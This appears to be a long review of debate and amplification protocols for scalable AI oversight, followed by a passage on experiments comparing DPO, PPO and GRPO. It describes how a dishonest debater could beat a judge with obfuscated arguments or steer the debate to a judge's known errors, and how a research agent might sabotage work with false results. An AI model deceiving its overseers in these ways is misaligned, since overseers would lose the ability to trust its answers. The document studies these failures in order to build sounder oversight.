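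PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues show that for any such problem, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if the debaters play optimally. Similarly, a novice at Go can't tell whether a move is good, but can count the score after two experts who disagree about the move play out the game.

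Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice says 169. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and she answers 95 below 500 and 74 above. The true count for the upper half is 73, so Bob points to that half, and Alice must split it the same way. After ten halvings one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only adds and subtracts. An honest Alice can't lose, because Bob never has a wrong count to point to. For primes below $2^{100}$ the debate takes about 100 rounds, whereas testing every number would take about $10^{30}$ tests.

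The judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation of $s$ elementary operations on bits. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, the operation's claimed result and its two inputs, a total of $\log_2 s + 3$ bits. For a computation of about a million operations, that is 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

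These results assume a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and don't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. When a question is too hard, they want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend that admission. This reward has to be balanced, because debate would be useless if admitting ignorance always won.

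### One path or the whole tree

PSPACE can also be defined as the problems that a computer can solve by splitting them into subproblems, and those into further subproblems, to a polynomial depth. Amplification corresponds to this process, so in theory it can solve the same problems as debate, although errors affect the two methods differently.

Suppose a question splits into ten smaller ones, each of those into ten more, and each of those into ten again, giving a tree with 1,000 questions, or leaves, at the bottom. Amplification builds its answer from all the leaves. Suppose the final answer is right only if every leaf is answered correctly, and each leaf is answered correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the rest. The probability that all of them are answered correctly is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent.

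A debate follows a single path through the tree of claims. Alice states her answer and the ten claims behind it, Bob picks the claim he thinks is false, and Alice supports it with ten more. After Bob's third choice, the judge checks one leaf. If the judge is wrong about one leaf in a thousand, that risk arises once instead of the thousand times it would if the judge checked all thousand leaves.

Debate, however, needs an opponent who can find the branch that contains the error. If one leaf is false and Bob picks the right branch 90 per cent of the time at each level, he reaches the false leaf in 73 per cent of debates. If he can only guess, he reaches it in one debate in a thousand. In amplification, nobody has to know where the errors are, but there must be very few of them.

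Debate also handles large numbers of options better than amplification. In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is which holiday destination is best. If the judge can compare any two places, a debate needs two turns: Alice names a place, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Amplification needs something like a knockout tournament, which takes more rounds as the number of places grows. Irving and colleagues note that this advantage disappears if the developer trains the model to choose subquestions that expose errors in the answers, which makes amplification more like debate.

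The 37 per cent figure depends on how the argument's leaves combine to give the final answer. If the answer depended on a majority of the leaves, a few wrong ones would rarely matter. The way they combine also determines how much a debate can achieve when Bob can't find the bad branch.

### What amplification assumes

Amplification requires that hard questions can be split into easier ones, an idea known as factored cognition. Harth (2020) explains in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* that this has to hold at every level of difficulty. If questions at one level can't be split into questions at the level below, or the overseer can't see how to split them, progress may stop there.

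The overseer must also combine the answers well. Christiano and colleagues say their key assumption is that a human coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. They also note that the developer has to choose the training questions carefully, because they must include the subquestions the overseer will ask.

The last assumption concerns distillation, the step in which the model learns to give the team's answer by itself. A distilled model is usually somewhat less accurate than the team it imitates, so each round of amplification has to gain more than distillation loses. Let $p_k$ be the model's accuracy after round $k$, $\delta$ the error that distillation adds, and $b$ the number of subquestions. If one wrong sub-answer spoils the result, then with independent errors

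$$p_{k+1} = (1-\delta)\,p_k^{\,b}.$$

With $b = 10$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the model's error rate is 0.1 per cent on the simplest questions, 1.1 per cent one level up, 10.5 per cent two levels up and 67 per cent three levels up. The overseer can prevent this growth by removing errors while combining answers. Asking three copies of the model each bottom-level question and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate on each question from 0.1 per cent to about 0.0003 per cent. The chance that all 1,000 bottom-level answers are right would then be 99.7 per cent. But this calculation again treats errors as independent, and copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

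One objection is that teams are hard to coordinate. Christiano and colleagues reply that human organisations often outperform individuals, and that the team only has to do slightly better than one copy. If ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one, the difference is still a useful training signal. The copies can work one after another, which suits tasks that are hard to do in parallel. Because training rewards each copy only for solving its own question, the overseer doesn't have to manage internal politics or conflicting interests.

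The evidence is less encouraging when people see only fragments of a problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Some problems seem to need to be considered as a whole, and Christiano and colleagues agree that dividing a problem can be much less efficient. They reply that the overseer splits questions only to produce training data. The trained model never has to split them the same way, and may learn shortcuts of its own.

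Another objection is that the overseer needs expertise. Designing a secure cipher requires trying to break it, and an overseer who knows little cryptanalysis may not know how to divide up that job. In debate, the judge would only have to recognise a successful attack. Christiano replies that the overseer can always fall back on trial and error, asking copies for several attacks and keeping the best. He concedes that this brings back the dangers of ordinary reinforcement learning, because it selects whatever looks best to the evaluator. He would prefer a safer way of splitting the task, but doesn't think finding one requires an expert.

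Christiano also accepts that imitating an expert exactly can be harder than doing the task, and that a rough imitation may be useless. For example, a robot that roughly imitates the movements for picking up a glass may drop it. He therefore expects amplification to combine imitation with reinforcement learning in the long run. Even so, no trained model will be able to match some of the team's answers. Harth's example is chess, which an unlimited team could play perfectly by searching every possible game. A trained model has to answer quickly, so distillation can succeed only where a much faster method exists.

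### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The original theory of debate assumes that an honest debater can always find the false branch of a dishonest opponent's argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this assumption, and they named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose $x$ is a 600-digit number, the product of two large random primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten intervals and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong, because the Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that $x$ is not prime, without revealing its factors. But to win he has to name the interval that contains a factor, then the right tenth of that interval, and so on. That amounts to factoring $x$, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer. Alice created the flaw with almost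 no effort, and she doesn't know where it is either.

The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every argument of this kind. If $x$ really is prime, Alice can make the same argument and Bob will again fail to find a flaw, but this time she will be right.

Amplification has the same weakness. An overseer might ask ten copies of the model to look for factors of $x$, each in a different interval. Each copy finds none, and the overseer wrongly concludes that $x$ is prime. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues add in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in Barnes's earlier experiments, so a debater may make one without planning to deceive.

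### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her argument in full. Both sides agree in advance on a procedure that would settle the question if a person had time to carry out every step. Alice records the result of each step, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Alice can't use the interval argument because she would have to go through more than $10^{300}$ candidate factors for a 600-digit number.

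"Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge do a feasible amount of work. For an argument of $T$ steps, the honest debater's work grows as $T\log T$, only slightly faster than the work of carrying out the argument once. The number of questions put to a human stays constant however long the argument is. Honesty is a dominant strategy because the honest debater wins against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power.

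Human judgements vary, so the team also proved a version for judgements that are partly random. Irving and colleagues had left this case open, noting that a dishonest Alice could choose a series of chance outcomes that each look plausible but together are extremely unlikely. In the newer protocol, each debater contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum is random as long as one of them is honest, so neither controls the outcome.

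One example in the paper is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and claims three-quarters of people would agree that the study is clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. The honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

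This version requires that small errors in the judgements don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. If shifting the probability of every judgement by a small amount changes the probability of the final answer by at most $K$ times as much, the number of human judgements grows as $K^2$ and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. For $K = 1$, the published protocol uses about 20 million samples of human judgement on a disputed step.

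The main restriction is that there must be an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. For a large software change, Alice would have to document why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The original form of debate lets the debaters skip most of that and go straight to the part in dispute. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately.

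### Letting Bob be uncertain

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, keeps the branching structure but changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues with her splitting that subclaim. At each level, she earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his earlier estimate and she correctly predicted the direction of the error. At the bottom, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

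Under these rules, Alice gains very little from the false primality argument. If one interval in ten contains a factor and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each interval a 10 per cent chance. Alice will probably pick an interval without a factor, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats the trick at the next level, the error falls to about 1 point. Her reward shrinks with it, because it is proportional to his error.

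But Bob can respond in the same way when $x$ really is prime, so an honest Alice loses too. To win, she needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on every subclaim being certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has $\rho = 10$, because if each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the errors can be arranged so that exactly one subclaim is always false and the conclusion always fails. If an argument instead concludes that a drug works because most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are.

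For an argument $d$ levels deep, the theorem has two parts. An honest Alice who has a stable argument, and can answer every subclaim in it, earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. And for every possible Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

$$\frac{\text{share of questions Alice answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is small if Bob does enough computation. So an Alice who often lies earns less than an honest one. The limit on her reward holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Stability only determines which true claims she can defend. A developer could also tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked.

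This guarantee is weaker than that of doubly-efficient debate in two ways. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. It also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best response to it. If the conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice's answers at equilibrium are right with probability above $1 - 5\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ now measures how closely the conditions hold.

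The Bob that the theorem describes may be hard to find. The proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that he exists but not how to train him. His size also grows as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 64 for $q = 2$ and about a billion for $q = 10$.

An early version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the proof with a definition that considers the probability of each subclaim separately. They then worked on a protocol that replaces Bob's estimates with random checks.

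### Ruling out fragile arguments

In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Bob shows this and wins immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, and that a majority would be enough. If the majority is actually against her, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be wrong or not support the claim. Bob would find one of them about a quarter of the time by checking one of the 66 at random. If Alice says only 50 papers support her, a single bad one would overturn her conclusion. Bob would have to check all 50, so he can reject the argument as too sensitive.

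When subclaims combine in other ways, Bob may need to pick some with higher probability than others. He finds these probabilities by solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, which requires him to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion but not to know which one is false. Any set of errors that could change the conclusion then has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of containing the subclaim he picks, where $\rho$ is the same stability measure as before. Over $d$ levels, a false claim loses with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With 99 papers at each of three levels and $\rho = 4$, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie. About 190 runs would catch it with 95 per cent probability, compared with 970,000 leaves in the full tree.

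The new protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but has a stronger guarantee. The guarantee holds for every question, and following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy for both sides.

| Protocol | Problems covered | What the honest side needs | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | All of PSPACE | Unlimited computing power | Optimal play gives the right answer |
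| Doubly-efficient (2023) | Arguments short enough to write out in full | Slightly more work than carrying out the argument | Honesty is a dominant strategy |
| Prover-estimator (2025) | Stable arguments | For Alice, answers to all her subclaims; for Bob, more computation than Alice | Answers are right on average at a Stackelberg equilibrium |
| Instance-optimal (2026) | Stable arguments | For Alice, the same; for Bob, an understanding of the argument's structure and about $\rho^d$ runs | Honesty is a dominant strategy on every question |

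Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can query but not inspect. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, any reliable check needs a number of queries proportional to $\rho^d$. They call the protocol instance-optimal because this limit applies to each argument separately. The query count includes Bob's own predictions of what people would say, so he can't avoid the limit by doing the work out of the judge's sight.

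For the tree with 1,000 leaves, where every leaf has to be right, $\rho$ is 10 and $\rho^d$ is 1,000, so debate saves no work unless Bob can find the bad branch himself. Mathematical proofs also need every step to be right. The 2025 paper suggests using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for those that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Some arguments may not need an opposing model. Li and colleagues cite Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), who obtained efficient single-model protocols for computations that still give the right answer when a small share of the human judgements are wrong.

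### From a sound game to a safe system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what such an argument would need for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent must have become good at debate, and this skill must imply that it is mostly honest. It must also stay honest while in use, and the setting must tolerate occasional errors. The theorems about debate mainly support the link between skill at debate and honesty.

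Debaters become good at debate only if training converges, and no theorem here guarantees that it will. Irving and colleagues describe how it could fail. Once both debaters are honest, they get no practice at exposing lies and could forget how. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Playing against older versions of the opponent may help, but doesn't always.

Training also needs enough exploration, because it can reinforce only the arguments that the debaters try. In the tree with one false leaf, a Bob who picks branches at random finds the flaw about once in 1,000 debates, so he rarely gets a reward to learn from. For stable arguments in prover-estimator debate, the useful signal appears after a number of debates proportional to $\rho^d$, which can be far fewer. The theorems also don't rule out that a capable model might avoid certain arguments on purpose.

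Tolerance for errors matters most when the theorem guarantees only average accuracy. An agent that answers 99 per cent of 10,000 questions correctly still gets 100 wrong, and the theorem doesn't limit how much harm those 100 errors can do. That may be acceptable for research that others will check, but not for irreversible actions.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The paper argues that alignment researchers have borrowed the term but tend to produce a justification after the system is built.

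All four protocols in the table also assume that the judge decides simple steps correctly, which people may not do. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human error, though it has one model answering a person's questions instead of two models debating. Its theorems limit the chance of ever accepting a false claim, given known limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes an error. But every extra check gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If a person gets each check right 99 per cent of the time, a true claim might pass all 20 checks only 82 per cent of the time.

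### Is there anything similar for reward modelling?

The closest equivalent is the NP row in the first table. A model trained on a judge's verdicts can solve problems that the judge couldn't, provided the judge can tell a good solution from a bad one. Neither reward modelling nor preference optimisation helps with solutions that the judge can't check. Recursive reward modelling aims to extend what the judge can evaluate, but, much like amplification, it assumes that evaluation can be split into parts that trained helpers can handle and that the helpers' errors don't build up.

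A debate with a reward model as its judge would inherit the reward model's errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 and left open whether their guarantees hold when the judge is wrong about some steps. The judge's average accuracy understates the danger, because the debaters choose which step the judge sees. If the judge is wrong about one statement in a thousand, a random check will rarely find that statement, but a dishonest debater who knows which one it is can try to steer the debate to it.

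## Training experiments on preference optimisation and reward models

Theory predicts that DPO and reward modelling will produce different policies when data or model capacity is limited. Since 2024, several teams have tested this by training copies of the same starting model with each method. The early studies trained the policy against the reward model using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. PPO samples responses from the policy and makes high-scoring ones more likely, while limiting how far each update can move the probabilities. It also trains a value model to predict the score that a partly written response will get. PPO learns from the advantage, which is the difference between a response's actual score and this prediction, instead of from the raw score.

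A newer algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), needs no value model. As *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) explains, GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the others in the group. In the simplest version, a response's advantage is its score minus the group average, so four responses that score 1, 0, 0 and 1 have advantages of 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5.

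Comparing DPO with PPO changes two things at once, because PPO uses a reward model and trains on responses the current policy has just generated, while standard DPO does neither. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes another way of training a policy on a reward model's scores, says that a like-for-like test should give both methods the same reward model, prompts and generation budget.

### DPO against PPO in 2024

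In early 2024 DPO led many academic benchmarks, yet the developers of ChatGPT and Claude used reward models and PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tried to explain the mismatch, starting with an extreme version of the earlier example with response D. Here the reference model never writes the unlabelled response, so the KL penalty for writing it is infinite and PPO avoids it completely. DPO's loss still permits a policy that writes it nine times out of ten. (A real language model gives every text some probability, so the penalty would be finite.)

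The team then trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although no labelled pair covered it. The reward model overrated unlabelled responses too, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

The main experiments used language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. In iterative DPO, the policy generates new responses between rounds of training, and a reward model or a set of software tests labels them.

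| Task and model | Measure | Start | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama 2 7B | Score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, Llama 2 7B | Safe responses | 41.6% | 55.4% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Easier code problems (APPS), Code Llama 34B | Solved within 5 attempts | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Contest code (CodeContests), Code Llama 34B | Solved with 10 submissions chosen from 1,000 programs | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

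In chat, iterative DPO closed about 60 per cent of the gap between DPO and PPO. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO's responses beat DPO's 42 per cent of the time and lost 30 per cent, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36 per cent and lost 28 per cent.

The team had fine-tuned the starting model on text from a different source than the safety data, and DPO performed poorly because of this mismatch. Fine-tuning the model on safe responses first raised DPO's safety rate to 71.8 per cent. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8 per cent, and removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8 per cent but made the model much less helpful. PPO needed none of these changes. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but was far less helpful, scoring −2.96 to PPO's 1.69 on a scale where an existing safety-trained model scores zero.

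The code results are harder to interpret. Test cases supplied the rewards for PPO and the labels for iterative DPO, so there was no reward model to compare. DPO's score of zero on contest problems looks like a collapsed training run, since the starting model could solve 15 per cent of them and the DPO model wrote meaningless snippets. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 29.4 per cent of the easier problems after PPO, compared with 30.0 per cent before it.

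PPO did well on code only after Xu and colleagues made three changes. They rescaled the advantages, which kept the updates steadier, and trained on much larger batches. They also let the reference model slowly follow the policy, so that the KL penalty no longer held a fast-improving policy close to its starting point. On the easier code problems, plain PPO cut the success rate from 38.6 per cent to 18.0. Adding the changes one at a time raised it to 38.1, 42.3 and 44.4. PPO's lead over DPO in code therefore came from tuning, which the team did on the same benchmarks it used for the comparison. In chat, PPO beat DPO even without the changes, which only raised its score from 0.706 to 0.718.

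Ivison and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of the data, algorithm, reward model and prompts separately. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, co-author Nathan Lambert reports that switching from DPO to PPO on the same data added 1.2 points to the overall score. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter policy improved some benchmarks but not others. Adding more reasoning prompts brought no reliable gain. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), summarises this line of work and also describes PPO's advantage over DPO as slight. It mentions gains from synthetic data annotated for helpfulness.

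### Fresh samples or a reward model?

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies online and offline with the same loss, IPO (a squared-loss relative of DPO), and changed only where the responses came from. The offline policies trained on a fixed dataset of labelled pairs. In online training, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and a preference model trained on that same dataset chose the better one. An 11-billion-parameter model labelled the dataset and scored the finished policies in place of human judges. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters.

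Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The gap was widest for summarisation and helpfulness. Unequal tuning probably doesn't explain the difference, because the team tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, although that one came from earlier work that had tuned it carefully for summarisation.

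To find the cause of the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. Training on them in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the general chat data. The shuffled run used the same responses and labels as the online run, so these can't explain most of the gap. But shuffling removed the match between each batch and the policy learning from it. The match can be loose, since light shuffling did no harm.

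This result is some evidence against the theory that DPO falls behind because its data leave out important responses, because the data here included every response from the online run. However, when the team replaced IPO with a loss that imitates the winner of each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Missing responses may therefore matter more for some losses than for others.

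Better responses didn't close the gap between offline and online training either. Offline training did poorly on pairs written entirely by the finished online policy, even though the 11-billion-parameter judge labelled them. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better, probably because they resemble the early stages of online training. The online policies wrote better responses than the offline ones even though they ranked just under 50 per cent of the labelled pairs correctly, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for the offline policies. The gap narrowed only slowly as policy size increased to 11 billion parameters.

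Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran a cleaner test on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same source of rewards in every arm for a given task. A program checked the final answers in mathematics, and an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the chat responses. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses in advance. In online DPO, the current policy wrote new ones at every step. In semi-online DPO, a copy of the policy, refreshed every few steps, wrote the responses. GPT-4o judged the chat results below.

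| Training | Mathematics (Math500) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In chat, the reward model also labelled the offline pairs, so having one can't explain why offline DPO did so much worse. Fresh samples account for about three quarters of online DPO's gain over the starting model on AlpacaEval, about half on Arena-Hard and a little under half on Math500. With fresh samples, DPO was about as good as GRPO. In mathematics, refreshing the copy only once every 100 steps worked just as well, scoring 58.9. In chat, that interval was too unstable, but refreshing every 5 or 10 steps worked.

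People can't label fresh responses at every training step, so online DPO usually relies on a reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the reward model scores the responses to each prompt, and DPO trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Using a reward model makes online DPO a form of reward modelling, with DPO's loss in place of reinforcement learning, and gives up the main simplification of the original method, which needs no separate reward model.

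These experiments measure what fresh samples add, but they don't isolate the value of the reward model. An experimenter could isolate it by running online DPO twice from the same starting model, with people labelling the new responses in one run and a reward model labelling them in the other. Swamy and colleagues came closer to this than most when they compared DPO on human labels with DPO on a reward model's rankings, but their reward-model run also included newly written summaries.

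*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that iterative DPO consistently beats the offline version, and explores how to get the benefit without repeatedly generating and labelling responses. According to *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), iterative training with only a few rounds, usually fewer than ten, is also much less likely to cause reward hacking than fully online training.

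### Larger comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Spangher and colleagues compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. They gave each algorithm the same compute budget, choosing three settings to vary and trying three values of each. All the policies started from versions of Gemma with 2 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model then compared their responses with those of the starting model:

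| Algorithm | Wins in summarisation | Wins in helpful and harmless chat |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

REINFORCE, a much older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, did as well as online DPO, so PPO's poor result doesn't count against reinforcement learning in general. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts and has a standard error of about 3 points, so the differences among the top methods are unreliable. PPO's deficit of about 10 points is harder to attribute to chance. But Spangher and colleagues varied only PPO's learning rate, KL weight and sampling temperature, and not the batch size, which had made a large difference to Xu and colleagues' code results.

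Other tests found PPO and GRPO nearly equal. *AgentArk* (2026) compared them using the same trained reward model and found PPO slightly better in most settings, typically by less than a percentage point, while GRPO needed much less computation. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports rewards of 0.575 for GRPO and 0.567 for PPO after 250 steps on an arithmetic puzzle.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained with GRPO, which uses fresh samples, solved 58.0 per cent of the test problems, compared with 54.4 per cent for a model trained to imitate correct solutions and 49.1 per cent for one trained with offline DPO. The advantage of fresh samples did not extend beyond the kind of problem used in training. The same GRPO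 and DPO models scored 26.6 and 26.5 per cent on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and neither differed noticeably from the starting model on general reasoning tests.

Li had no GRPO results for the two larger sizes, so the study can't show whether that advantage lasts. The ranking of the offline methods did change with model size. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and corrects for response length, was the worst at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8 per cent and imitation scored 76.4. Much of this reversal came from formatting. The stricter marking scheme gave credit only for answers in the expected format. Under a more lenient one, SimPO scored about 81 and imitation about 80.

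Li also tested 20 versions of the DPO loss with five runs each, and none was significantly better than the original. The highest-scoring version beat the original by 4.1 points, but this difference wasn't significant after the study's strict correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment rules out a large improvement from these losses at their default settings, but not one of a few points.

Offline DPO can still outperform other methods when its preference pairs teach exactly the skill being tested. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compared nine training recipes on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It tested context grounding, the ability to answer from a supplied passage even when it contradicts what the model has already learned. DPO gained the most in every comparison and scored close to the maximum on questions like those in its training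 data. The GRPO recipes gained little, and the confidence intervals for two of them included zero. One of the tests matched DPO's training data, which favours DPO, but DPO also gained the most on a separate dataset.

The newer chat and mathematics results mostly confirm that offline DPO performs worse than methods that train on fresh samples. They don't support the stronger claim from 2024 that PPO beats DPO even when DPO gets new data, because online DPO did about as well as the best reinforcement learning algorithms in both kinds of task. The question is less settled for code, because Lanchantin, Li and Spangher didn't train on it. Xu and colleagues updated DPO's data only between rounds, and none of the newer studies tested whether continuous updates would have made it competitive on programming problems.

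In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, skill didn't transfer between chat and mathematics. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both gave a score of 57.3, almost as high as training on mathematics alone, and slightly better chat scores than training on chat alone.

### What the extra performance costs

The memory figures below assume that every model has 7 billion parameters, and they exclude the memory used to process text. A model in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a model that only runs needs 2.

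| Method | Models in training | Models only running | Memory | New responses during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB | None |
| Online DPO | Policy | Reference, reward | 140 GB | At least two per prompt |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward | 140 GB | A group per prompt |
| PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 252 GB | At least one per prompt |

On this estimate, a reward model adds only about a tenth to DPO's memory needs. PPO's value model accounts for most of the extra memory because it has to be trained alongside the policy. When a program can check the answers, online DPO and GRPO don't need a reward model.

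Generating responses takes time as well. In Li's experiments, GRPO needed two GPUs instead of one. At 0.5 billion parameters, it used 46 times as much compute as the offline methods and did slightly worse than the best of them. At 1.5 billion, it was the most accurate method but took about six times as long as imitation. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 for generating responses. Semi-online DPO can reduce the delay because the training and generating machines don't have to wait for each other at every step. Online DPO updates on only two responses per prompt, which takes less memory than training on a whole group. Groups larger than eight didn't improve GRPO's mathematics results.

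Once trained, a reward model can label any number of new responses, and the only further cost is running it. Lanchantin and colleagues used an existing reward model for chat and collected no new human labels, so their costs exclude whatever its developers spent on data. Offline DPO avoids that expense but may need better-matched pairs, as the repairs to the safety dataset showed.

Both approaches can take a lot of tuning. PPO's success on the easier code problems ranged from 18 to 44 per cent depending on its settings. In Li's study at 1.5 billion parameters, two GRPO variants that treat each response as a single unit scored 39.6 and 5.2 per cent, compared with 58.0 for the version that works token by token. The 20 DPO losses varied less, although the worst scored 11.5 points below the original. With online DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues often saw training suddenly diverge and had to adjust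 the optimiser. In mathematics, responses could also shrink abruptly if the reference model stayed fixed.

### Who scores the results

In chat experiments, another model usually assigns the final score, and the choice of judge can change the ranking. GPT-4o gave Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO policy a win rate of 62.8 per cent on AlpacaEval, while an older version of GPT-4 gave it 83.1 per cent. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o gave GRPO 54.3 and online DPO 50.4, while the older judge gave them 55.0 and 60.1. Both judges scored offline DPO far lower, so the evidence that it performs worse is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the top methods.

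Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge was right about 70 per cent of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a policy that always wrote the better response would win only about 70 per cent of comparisons. Several of the top methods scored close to that, which is another reason to treat their order as weak evidence of which is better.

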